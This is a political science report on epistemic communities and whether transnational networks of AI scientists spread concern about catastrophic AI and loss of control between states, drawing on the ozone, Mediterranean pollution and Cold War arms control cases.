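# Transnational networks of AI scientists and the spread of catastrophe concern between states

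## What an epistemic community is and how its influence is shown

In political science, an epistemic community is a network of experts whose shared account of a problem helps shape what governments want to do about it. Scholars have used the idea since the early 1990s to explain how states came to agree on subjects such as the ozone layer and nuclear arms control. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because, since 2023, scientists from China and the West have met at forums such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed joint warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The causal question is whether scientists abroad played a part when a government starts to speak of losing control of AI.

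Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In this report, catastrophe concern means the wider belief that advanced AI could cause mass death or permanent loss of human control, held strongly enough to call for policy. An official can use the phrase "loss of control" without holding that belief, because the phrase might instead refer to a company losing track of where its software runs or a state losing control over what its citizens read.

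Similarity between what scientists say and what a government says is weak evidence that the scientists influenced it. Two governments may share a view because their officials read the same news, reacted to the same accident, or listened to scientists at home who have never met a foreign colleague. Diffusion is the narrower claim that a belief or policy spreads from one state to another through identifiable contacts.

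### What the members share

Most later work starts from the definition in Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common. The AI examples here only illustrate these features and are not evidence that actual scientists share them.

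- Principled beliefs, meaning the values that give members a reason to act. Someone might hold that no country's lead in AI is worth a risk to everybody's life.
- Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which measures would change it. One such belief would be that loss of control becomes likelier when developers let systems work alone for long periods before anyone can check their reasoning.
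- Tests of validity, the standards by which members weigh evidence. They might count an experiment that other laboratories have repeated and discount an anecdote about a chatbot.
- A policy enterprise, or a common set of practices aimed at a common set of problems. Drafting safety tests that a developer must pass before releasing a system would be an example.

An epistemic community sets its own tests of validity. Haas acknowledged that his theory therefore explains the political influence of advice and leaves open whether the advice is correct. Even if scientists persuaded every government to fear loss of control over AI, the probability of it happening would be no less uncertain.

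In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) argues that diplomats, generals and clergy can form epistemic communities, as natural scientists do, because professionalism and society's willingness to recognise their expertise hold such groups together. Cross also treats these communities as stronger or weaker, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked whether one existed. Cross proposes judging strength by how rigorously a profession selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, which professional norms they share, and how strongly they identify with one another. Cross hypothesises that cohesion makes a group more persuasive, but this still needs comparative testing.

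The term is also now used rather loosely. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, chapters and books that cite Haas's essay, but noted that few of them identified a community by the four shared elements. Most used the phrase as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy. A definition that broad would leave the theory unable to predict anything.

### From uncertainty to institutions

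Haas's causal account begins with officials who don't know what to do, because the consequences of a decision are hard to estimate and success depends partly on what other states choose. They lack an explanation of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, which neither raw data nor guesses about a rival's intentions can provide. It often takes a crisis to make officials depart from their habits, though experts sometimes prompt this themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

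Cross doubts that crises matter so much. On this view, uncertainty is almost permanent in international politics, and more of it does not reliably give experts more influence. A group may need to have earned a hearing before a crisis begins. The disagreement is partly about which period to study, since someone who examines only the months after a shock could miss years of quiet persuasion.

Officials then turn to experts, for various reasons. Some want to understand the problem. Others, as Haas acknowledged, want support for a policy they have already chosen, a reason to wait, or somebody to share the blame. He added that experts called in for these reasons sometimes carry policy further than the officials intended. But it matters who chose the experts. Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed on their own in universities and laboratories from those that officials assembled to justify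 a decision. The first kind may supply both the goals of a policy and the means, whereas the second mostly supplies means to a goal the government already had. If a ministry selects scientists because they agree with it, their later agreement is very weak evidence of influence.

Then officials adopt the experts' account of the problem. Haas calls this step interpretation. It is central to the theory because it can change what a state believes its interests are. A security official might regard a rival's AI accident as the rival's misfortune. If she comes to believe that an uncontrollable system built anywhere would endanger her own country, she acquires an interest in the rival's safety practices, even though the balance of power hasn't changed. Experts can also narrow officials' choices by persuading them that some options would not work.

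Dunlop lists five mechanisms that can lead to that adoption: officials may update their beliefs on new evidence, come to share the experts' values, calculate that expert backing brings an advantage, borrow the experts' authority to look legitimate, or accept the advice out of habit. Any of these could produce the same sentence in a minister's speech. One mechanism can also follow another. In Dunlop's research on growth hormones in farming, European Commission officials first dealt with their experts out of calculation and were later socialised into the experts' way of thinking.

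Finally, members of the community take seats on advisory and regulatory bodies or join the secretariats of international organisations, where they can keep applying their view of the problem after public attention has moved on. Institutionalisation, the fixing of experts' beliefs in offices, rules or standards that outlast the people who brought them, makes their influence last. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) argues that the influence persists mainly through the institutions that the experts help to create.

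Haas describes two ways a belief can spread between states. An epistemic community may become transnational through conferences, journals and joint research, so that its members advise several governments at once. Alternatively, one government or international organisation may adopt the community's ideas, and its officials then persuade officials elsewhere. Persuasion between officials is harder to trace back to scientists, since the government being persuaded may have heard only from diplomats.

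Contact between experts does not guarantee that they will agree, either. Dunlop's work on growth hormones found that European and American expert communities read the same scientific evidence differently, and each side's government used its experts to justify going its own way. Dunlop also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, who work from the same physics but whose policy preferences varied with their left-right values and national setting.

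Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly limits how far policy follows expert preferences. He pointed to a study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in which expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. According to Cross's review of later research, experts persuade more easily when they can reach the top decision-makers, when the terms of the debate are still open, when rival groups are less united, when respected quantitative data exist, and when their aims fit existing institutional norms. There is also some support for the view that they do better on natural systems than on social ones. Catastrophic risk from AI looks like a hard case on several of these counts, because nobody has yet observed the danger at full scale and states want the technology for economic and military reasons. But the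 novelty of the problem and the uncertainty about it make expert influence more likely.

### Groups that look similar

Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups by asking whether members share values and whether they share causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community share both, and much lobbying by scientists does not come from such a group. Members of a profession such as economics share methods and much causal knowledge but not a set of political values, though a subgroup such as the Keynesians might. Interest groups and social movements can unite around common aims even when their members disagree about how the problem works.

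The international management of whaling, one of the cases in Haas's volume, involved several of these groups. The scientists who studied whales formed the epistemic community. Managers in the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and environmentalists ran a lobbying coalition. All three had views on how many whales people should kill, and some of those views no doubt overlapped.

An advocacy network consists of campaigners in different countries united by shared ideals. Cross gives the example of a gathering of "Free Tibet" activists, who act from moral conviction even if they take advice from human rights lawyers who do form an epistemic community. A social movement is broader and looser and draws on mass participation, so an expert may march in one without speaking for it as an expert.

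The most useful test of whether a group is an epistemic community is probably how it responds to evidence against its theory. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. Dunlop quotes his earlier wording, that they would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". Haas thought that real experts sometimes behave this way under pressure, and mentioned atmospheric scientists employed in industry who kept to their scientific views against their company's immediate economic needs. Applying the test to AI requires some idea of which experimental result would lead a worried scientist to stop calling for limits, and few people in any field say in advance what would change their minds.

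Critics think the concept's boundaries are too neat. Cross reports the objections that experts may be pursuing their careers or their own country's strategic interest, that they compete with other groups who may be more convincing, and that they succeed only by joining political coalitions and bargaining like everyone else. These objections don't invalidate the concept, but they make it unsafe to infer a person's motives from a professorship. The same AI scientist may advise a ministry, own shares in a developer and sign a campaign letter. Researchers need to find out in each case which of these activities reached the government and which one it responded to.

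### Four grades of influence

Haas's cases concerned international policy coordination, and Dunlop warns against making that the standard. Coordination is the most that experts can achieve. They are seldom in the room when politicians take the decision, and much of their effect is indirect, through what officials have learned. A scale that starts lower is therefore more useful:

1. Access to officials. A minister, regulator or adviser meets the experts, asks them for evidence or appoints them to a panel.
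2. Adopted wording. A government uses the experts' terms, or their account of cause and effect, in a speech, strategy or law.
3. New institutions. The government sets up an office, rule or standard that carries the concern forward, ideally with staff and a budget.
4. Policy that costs the state something. To reduce the danger, the state gives up money, speed, a military option or a commercial advantage that it would otherwise have kept.

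Changes in a state's wording, institutions and policy don't have to occur in that order. A government might found an institute for prestige and only later adopt the language of the people it hired. Wording is the easiest to change, and a state may do so to appear responsible or to embarrass a competitor. Founding an institution takes more effort, though its sponsors can cut its funding or give it a different job. A policy that requires real sacrifice is the hardest to fake, but it also tends to have the most causes, because a state rarely accepts such a sacrifice on one group's advice. This makes the experts' influence on it difficult to isolate.

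The terms used to describe access come from diplomacy. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes Track 1.5 as a conversation between non-governmental experts and officials who attend in an unofficial capacity, and Track 2 as one between unofficial representatives with no government participation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes a Sino-American Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy, which two American policy institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. It brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers.

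In practice the tracks overlap. A professor at a Track 2 meeting may have something close to instructions from their government, and an official at a Track 1.5 meeting may be there in a private capacity in name only. The distinction still affects what a meeting can be used to show. A Track 1.5 meeting shows access by itself, because officials were present. A Track 2 meeting shows that experts talked to experts, so any claim of access depends on a participant having briefed someone in government afterwards. Unofficial talks can also become official. USIP notes that the talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and had become Track 1 by the end. But an official dialogue that follows an unofficial one did not necessarily result from it, since the governments may have had their own reasons to start talking.

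### Tracing the process

Researchers usually use process tracing to test claims about an epistemic community's influence. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, describe it as causal inference within a single case, in which researchers weigh alternative explanations against the evidence. In practice, they follow people, documents and dates from the supposed cause to the supposed effect.

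Haas called his own method straightforward but painstaking. The researcher first identifies the community's members, for example from names that recur on delegation lists or from the authorship of background papers for negotiators. The researcher then reconstructs their beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. Early material is especially valuable because a scientist who voices a concern only after the government has done so may be following the government. The next step is to trace the members' activities and look for their effect on particular decision-makers at particular times. Finally, the researcher looks for rival explanations and asks which other realistic policies were dropped because of the experts' advice.

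He also wanted researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the years before, during and after its activity. This is difficult for AI because the main warnings are public and circulate everywhere, so it is hard to find a government that has not been exposed to them. Differences in governments' direct contact with the community are easier to establish. Dunlop adds that the period under study should be long, since an idea may shape policy well after the people who proposed it have ceased to be involved.

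Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes several tests of a hypothesis, including a "hoop test", which it must pass to survive, and a "smoking gun" test, which strongly confirms it if it passes. Dates often provide a hoop test. If a government's experts were already warning of loss of control in internal papers before they had any contact with the foreign network or its writings, the network can't have introduced the idea. Passing that test proves little, because many things happen before a government changes its mind. Researchers usually look for smoking-gun evidence in documents from inside the drafting process.

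An example with numbers makes the difference plain. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a government publishes an AI strategy that warns of loss of control, and a researcher wants to know whether a transnational network of scientists mattered to that passage. Before looking at the details she puts the probability at 30%. Call the hypothesis that the network mattered $H$ and a new piece of evidence $E$. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

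$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

She finds that the strategy's wording matches a statement the network signed. The phrases were in general use, so she puts the probability of a match at 0.6 if the network mattered and 0.4 if it didn't. The probability that the network mattered rises to $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28)$, or about 39%. If she had instead found a note by one of the strategy's drafters citing the network as the source of the passage, the probability would have risen further. Such notes rarely come to light, so she puts the probability of finding one at 0.2 if the network mattered and only 0.02 if it didn't, which gives $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.014)$, or about 81%.

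| Evidence | Probability if the network mattered | Probability if it did not | Revised figure if found | Revised figure if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching wording | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Drafter's note citing the network | 0.2 | 0.02 | 81% | 26% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the wording and 10 for the note. The wording was three times as likely to turn up as the note if the network mattered, but it is much weaker evidence because it was also quite likely to turn up if the network didn't. The result also depends on the starting figure. *Bayesian Answers*, a textbook chapter on this kind of inference, compares this figure to the prevalence of an illness. The more common the illness, the more likely it is that someone who tests positive has it. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only about 53% on seeing the drafter's note.

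Researchers can easily overstate the evidence with this method, mostly by accident. One way is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Treating five matching phrases as independent finds would raise the researcher's estimate from 30% to about 76%, but if the drafter copied them all from one newspaper article, they amount to a single find. Another is to leave the rival explanation vague. The 0.4 in the example combines the different ways the wording could have got there without the network. Suppose the serious rival is that domestic scientists, who read the same papers as their foreign colleagues, wrote the passage unprompted. Matching wording is then about as likely under either explanation, so finding it should barely change the estimate.

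Real cases have no agreed probabilities, and Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, concludes that explicitly using Bayesian arithmetic holds "promise, but not yet proof" of improving such research. The reasoning is useful even without the figures, especially for judging missing evidence. In the example, failing to find a drafter's note lowers the estimate only from 30% to 26%. In a state that almost never releases internal papers, the chance of finding such a note might be 0.02 if the network mattered and 0.002 if it didn't. Finding a note would be just as strong evidence as before, since the ratio is still 10, but failing to find one would lower the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

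## How expert networks moved governments on pollution, ozone and nuclear arms

Most of the evidence that expert networks can change what governments want comes from a few cases between the 1950s and the early 1990s involving marine pollution, the ozone layer and nuclear arms. All ended in some kind of agreement, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of how often it occurs.

### The Mediterranean

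By the early 1970s untreated sewage, oil and industrial waste were polluting the Mediterranean, and no coastal state could clean it up alone. Cooperation looked unlikely because some of these states were enemies and governments on the poorer southern shore suspected that pollution control would hold back their industry. But in 1975 the coastal states approved a joint Mediterranean Action Plan under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and in 1980 they agreed rules on pollution from the land, which is more expensive to control than dumping at sea.

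In *Do regimes matter?*, Haas (1989) argues that the Mediterranean Action Plan gave a group of experts power they had lacked, and that they then steered their governments towards new objectives. Much of their influence therefore came after the plan and depended on it. UNEP supplied laboratories around the Mediterranean with equipment and training for measuring pollution. Ministries began to consult the scientists who worked there, and people who shared their views took posts in new environmental agencies. In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas (1995) describe how experts in general can follow this route, winning over an international secretariat and then using its technical and financial assistance to reach national governments.

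The main evidence for this account is that governments tended to adopt stronger controls in countries where the experts had secured a place in the administration. Algeria's government, openly suspicious of environmental policy in the early 1970s, later accepted the controls on pollution from the land.

UNEP's money is an obvious rival explanation, since a government that received free equipment had a reason to take part whatever it believed about the sea. Dunlop nonetheless treats the case as persuasion, in which officials came to hold new environmental standards as their own. Aid can explain why a poor country joined a monitoring programme, but it explains less well why the same country accepted rules that would cost its factories money. Critics have also objected that much of the research measures whether governments obeyed the plan rather than whether the sea became cleaner. That objection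 matters more for judging the plan than for judging whether experts moved governments.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 and a few other countries did the same, but European producers resisted further controls and international talks made little progress for years.

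According to Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. Haas credits its members with influencing the timing and strictness of the controls. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina and Rowland, Paul Crutzen in Germany, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and Robert Watson of NASA. It also lists two US State Department officials, Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, and John Negroponte.

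If Benedick, who negotiated the treaty, counts as a member of the community, then it is true almost by definition that the community influenced the treaty. Cross would answer that experts often work inside government and still act independently, so what they say matters more than where they work. But Benedick was a career diplomat, not an atmospheric chemist. Researchers could test Haas's claim more easily by treating him as someone the scientists persuaded and looking for evidence of what he thought before he met them.

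Governments went from agreeing to study ozone loss to agreeing to cut CFCs in two and a half years. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. Two months later Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen steeply since the 1970s. Negotiations on controls began in December 1986. The United States asked for CFCs to be nearly eliminated, and the European Community asked for much smaller cuts. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

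Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) is probably the best-known challenge to Haas's account. Litfin argues that agreement on the science did not by itself lead governments to a policy, because delegations that accepted the same assessments drew different conclusions from them. Policy depended on how people framed the findings. "Knowledge brokers", such as staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, did much of this framing as they translated the science for politicians. They directed attention to the total chlorine that would build up in the atmosphere over decades, which made delay look dangerous even when models predicted only modest ozone losses in the near term. Litfin also gives great weight to the Antarctic ozone hole. Negotiators formally left it out of their deliberations because no model had predicted it and scientists still disputed its cause, but it alarmed people and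 made precaution easier to defend.

The dates support Litfin on this last point. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) describes major changes in scientific understanding after the Protocol was adopted, and revisits the 1985 claims about the Antarctic in that context. Governments had therefore signed before scientists could fully explain the most alarming observation. Haas's theory can account for some of this, because he expects officials to turn to experts after a shock and counts framing a problem as part of what experts do. The two accounts still differ on how far the science constrained the outcome. If Litfin is right, other brokers working from the same findings could have produced a weaker treaty, or none.

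A more material explanation is that the United States pushed for a treaty because its own industry could accept one. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980 because there was no market for more expensive substitutes. In September 1986 it supported international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created the demand. American firms had already lost most of their domestic spray-can market, and a worldwide rule would also bind their European competitors.

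But DuPont returned to substitutes because the science led it to expect regulation. Haas includes manufacturers among those the community informed and advised, so the company's change of mind may be part of the influence he describes. Something similar happened after the treaty. In March 1988 a panel under Watson reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990.

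Nobody can see CFCs or the ozone layer, so without the scientists governments would have had nothing to negotiate about. Few cases offer such strong evidence that scientists made a difference. It is much harder to credit them with the Montreal Protocol's figure of a 50% cut, which was a compromise between the American and European positions.

### Arms control and the 1972 treaty

Around 1960, American strategists and scientists, among them the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that a country can make itself less safe by defending its cities against nuclear missiles. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If the undefended side attacks first, 900 warheads get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. The rival therefore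 has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis. If both sides give up their defences, both can still retaliate after an attack, and neither gains much by attacking first.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this reasoning to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small. This community was national, unlike the ozone scientists. The American government selected the community's ideas as the basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union. Adler also describes the community as a group of factions that shared common ground against various rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to be influential.

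The ideas reached Moscow through at least two channels, scientists and officials. During the 1960s American physicists made the case against missile defences to Soviet colleagues at private conferences. Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who later directed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), went to Moscow five times late in the decade to argue for a treaty. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, written by a participant in the later talks, credits such discussions with helping to lay the treaty's foundation. At a summit in June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on defences. Kosygin refused, maintaining that defensive weapons did not drive the arms race, but within a few years Soviet negotiators were asking for a treaty on defences alone.

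Persuasion is only one possible reason for that change. Adler contrasts the account with structural realism, a family of theories in which the distribution of power between states determines how they behave. A realist would point out that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers, so limits no longer locked in its inferiority. The United States had also started building its own missile defence, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race in advanced electronics. Existing defences were expensive and fairly easy to overwhelm. Each side could have wanted limits for these reasons without accepting any American theory.

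Both explanations predict much the same treaty, so its text is not evidence for one over the other. Records of Soviet officials arguing with each other in the strategists' terms would help more. The evidence that the idea took hold among Soviet scientists is better. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a space-based missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that a new Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote an open letter asking its American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defence. Stone and Frank von Hippel, the chairman of the FAS, replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. By then the American argument against missile defence had firmer support in the Soviet Academy of Sciences than in the White House. The letter is good evidence that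 the idea spread between scientists, but weaker evidence that Soviet leaders accepted it, because the letter also suited their government's aim of stopping SDI.

### Pugwash and the scientists around Gorbachev

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed. They attended as individuals, in what are now called Track 2 talks. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) credits the conferences with an impact in many countries. Pugwash later won the Nobel Peace Prize. But governments were slow to listen. Institutions on both sides tended to regard the scientists as "amateurs", according to Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*.

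The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, which von Hippel and colleagues call an exaggeration. Soviet officials distrusted the American demand for many on-site inspections. Scientists at Pugwash had suggested sealed automatic seismic stations as a way round the problem, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up a version of the idea in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, but the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections.

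Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the main study of how such contacts affected Soviet policy, draws on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. Evangelista argues that influence came late and then fast because the Soviet system was secretive and centralised. Outsiders had almost no access unless somebody near the top would listen, but once they had persuaded the leader, policy could change at once. In the United States, by contrast, scientists could easily testify to Congress or write for newspapers, but so could their opponents, and a proposal could fail at many stages.

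In the 1980s Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had access to the Soviet leadership. He had developed high-powered lasers, and the leadership had brought him into its reviews of missile defence proposals. He and Roald Sagdeev, director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, had also discussed arms control with senior American physicists. In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany one of its younger members, Mikhail Gorbachev, on a trip to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. On 6 August Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and he extended the moratorium through 1986 even though Reagan declined to join it. Western scientists had no comparable access and worked largely through Velikhov and Sagdeev.

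The monitoring of the moratorium is easier to trace than the decision to begin it. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." In May 1986 he and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow, where Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the group and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Despite his earlier remark, Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval before he signed. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, which makes it easier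 to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes.

The American response began quickly but took years to become law. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended a Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986. Supporters took another six years to win enough votes in the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. Gorbachev had announced a Soviet moratorium within five months of taking office, a contrast one would expect from Evangelista's argument.

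Velikhov used the same openness in the dispute over missile defences. In 1987 he took American members of Congress and journalists to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the US government considered a breach of the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar and unsuitable for directing a battle. It still violated the treaty, which required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down. This was a concession by the Soviet Union, but American officials had also been complaining about the radar through their own channels, so it is uncertain how much the scientists influenced the decision.

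A later episode in the account by von Hippel and colleagues leaves much less doubt about the experts' influence. From 1990 to 1993 Cochran, Paine, von Hippel and Sergei Kortunov, an official in the Soviet foreign ministry, organised workshops on what to do with surplus warheads. At one of them, in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the highly enriched uranium from warheads and selling it as fuel for nuclear power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea, Neff publicised it in *The New York Times*, and officials in the Clinton administration and Congress took it up. Between 1993 and 2013 the resulting deal disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors. Neff's influence is easy to trace because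 he put the idea directly to a responsible official on a known occasion, and the deal closely matched his proposal. But the fuel sales also brought in about $17 billion, which gave the Russian government good reason to agree even if it was not worried about loose uranium.

Evangelista disputed a common view that the activists achieved almost nothing and that Reagan's government ended the Cold War by itself. A harder objection is that Gorbachev already wanted to limit arms. The Soviet economy could hardly afford another arms race, and he may have listened to Velikhov because they agreed. The account by von Hippel and colleagues is consistent with this, since it places Velikhov close to Gorbachev before the moratorium but reports no conversation in which he proposed it. Khrushchev had also tried a unilateral moratorium in 1958. The three physicists are describing their own achievements forty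 years later, though they say that many others contributed. The archives may not settle the question. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes from a conversation, records that Evangelista found less in the Soviet files than one might hope.

The evidence that scientists influenced Soviet arms policy is strongest for the methods it used. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to spend less on weapons, and Sagdeev's studies gave him a way to do so by recommending cheap countermeasures to SDI instead of a Soviet copy. In July 1989 the Soviet military lent Soviet and American physicists a nuclear-armed cruiser, the *Slava*, for a day so that they could test whether radiation detectors would reveal the warheads on board. Velikhov had obtained the ship with Gorbachev's backing. A detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from 70 metres away. Economic trouble does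 not explain why the military agreed to this, since Soviet governments had resisted intrusive inspection since the 1950s. It is hard to imagine the test happening without people on both sides who knew how to run it and trusted each other.

### When such communities succeed

The arms control cases suggest that experts can influence governments even when the harm they warn about can't be measured. The research Cross reviews found that respected quantitative data help, and the pollution and ozone cases fit that finding. But nobody had data on a war between nuclear superpowers, and Adler argues that leaders therefore based their expectations of one on abstract theories and models. Without data, anyone with a convincing model may have more influence, including the experts' opponents.

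Agreement among experts looks closer to a requirement for influencing governments. Cross notes that governments adopted their first international sanitary guidelines only after scientists had settled, in the late 1890s, whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Rival experts can also organise. Dunlop cites research on AIDS policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different account of the illness and radically different prescriptions. Cross's hypothesis that cohesive groups persuade better is harder to check against these cases. The American and Soviet physicists of the 1980s met often and informally, as the hypothesis requires, but so did some Pugwash scientists in years when few people in power were listening.

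Experts' access to governments explains more of the timing. They gained it through a UN secretariat on Mediterranean pollution, the State Department on ozone, and one physicist in Gorbachev's Moscow on nuclear arms. Haas and Haas add that international organisations change course only when a coalition of leading states takes up the experts' ideas, and that a majority of weak states is not enough. They call such learning rare and expect an order built on it to stay stable for perhaps a decade, because no expert consensus goes unchallenged for long. The ABM Treaty, however, lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

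Governments seem to give costs more weight once they know them. According to a study of European acid rain policy that Cross summarises, experts are more likely to have influence early on, while the costs of change are still unknown and existing policies are unclear. Many people who had worked on the Montreal Protocol expected to repeat its success on climate change, and climate scientists largely agreed about the cause of warming. But the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 achieved far less, at a time when replacing fossil fuels would have cost much more than replacing CFCs.

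The cases give mixed support to the idea that experts need a crisis to influence governments. The Antarctic hole was the kind of shock Haas had in mind, but ozone scientists had already been making their case for eleven years, which fits Cross's view that a group has to earn its hearing beforehand. No comparable shock preceded the ABM Treaty, and it was a later change of leader that gave scientists their opening in Moscow. Dunlop advises researchers to study long periods. The Pugwash case supports this advice, since a researcher who stopped in 1984 would have concluded that its scientists had achieved rather little since the partial test ban.

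| Condition | Mediterranean | Ozone | ABM Treaty | Gorbachev's test moratorium and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes, in samples of seawater | Only a prediction in 1974, then a measured Antarctic loss in 1985 | No, only models of a war that had not happened | Instruments could detect tests, but not measure the risk of war |
| Agreement among experts | Broad | Strong on the basic chemistry, incomplete on the Antarctic hole | Several factions with common ground, against rivals who favoured defences | Strong between the FAS and the Soviet committee, with opponents in the weapons industries |
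| Access to rulers | Through UNEP and national agencies | Members inside the State Department and NASA | Direct in Washington, mostly through officials and visiting scientists in Moscow | Direct, through Velikhov |
| Cost of acting | Moderate, with UNEP aid for monitoring | Moderate once substitutes looked feasible | Fairly low, since the defences were expensive and unreliable | High for the moratorium, which was one-sided, and lower for the inspections |
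| Triggering event | Visible pollution, with no single disaster | The Antarctic findings of 1985 | None, though both sides had begun building defences | SDI in 1983 and Gorbachev's rise in 1985 |

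## Whether scientists who fear AI catastrophe form such a community

The scientists who warn of AI catastrophe easily meet Haas's requirement of recognised expertise. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Their best-known Chinese counterparts include Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is harder to establish that they share the values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and policy aims that would make them an epistemic community.

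### Values

Yao, Zhang and Bengio have signed joint statements that treat an AI catastrophe as a danger to all of humanity. That is a weak basis for a community, because almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction. The worried scientists differ from their colleagues mainly in how much weight they give to an uncertain chance of an enormous loss, and they seem to have reached this view in different ways.

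One Western route is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, along with longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter a great deal morally. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these ideas are foundational to the field of AI safety. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that web forums and career advice help to sustain. Their use of the term is looser than Haas's because it concerns how a group produces knowledge and recruits people. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain*, effective altruism has chapters around the world.

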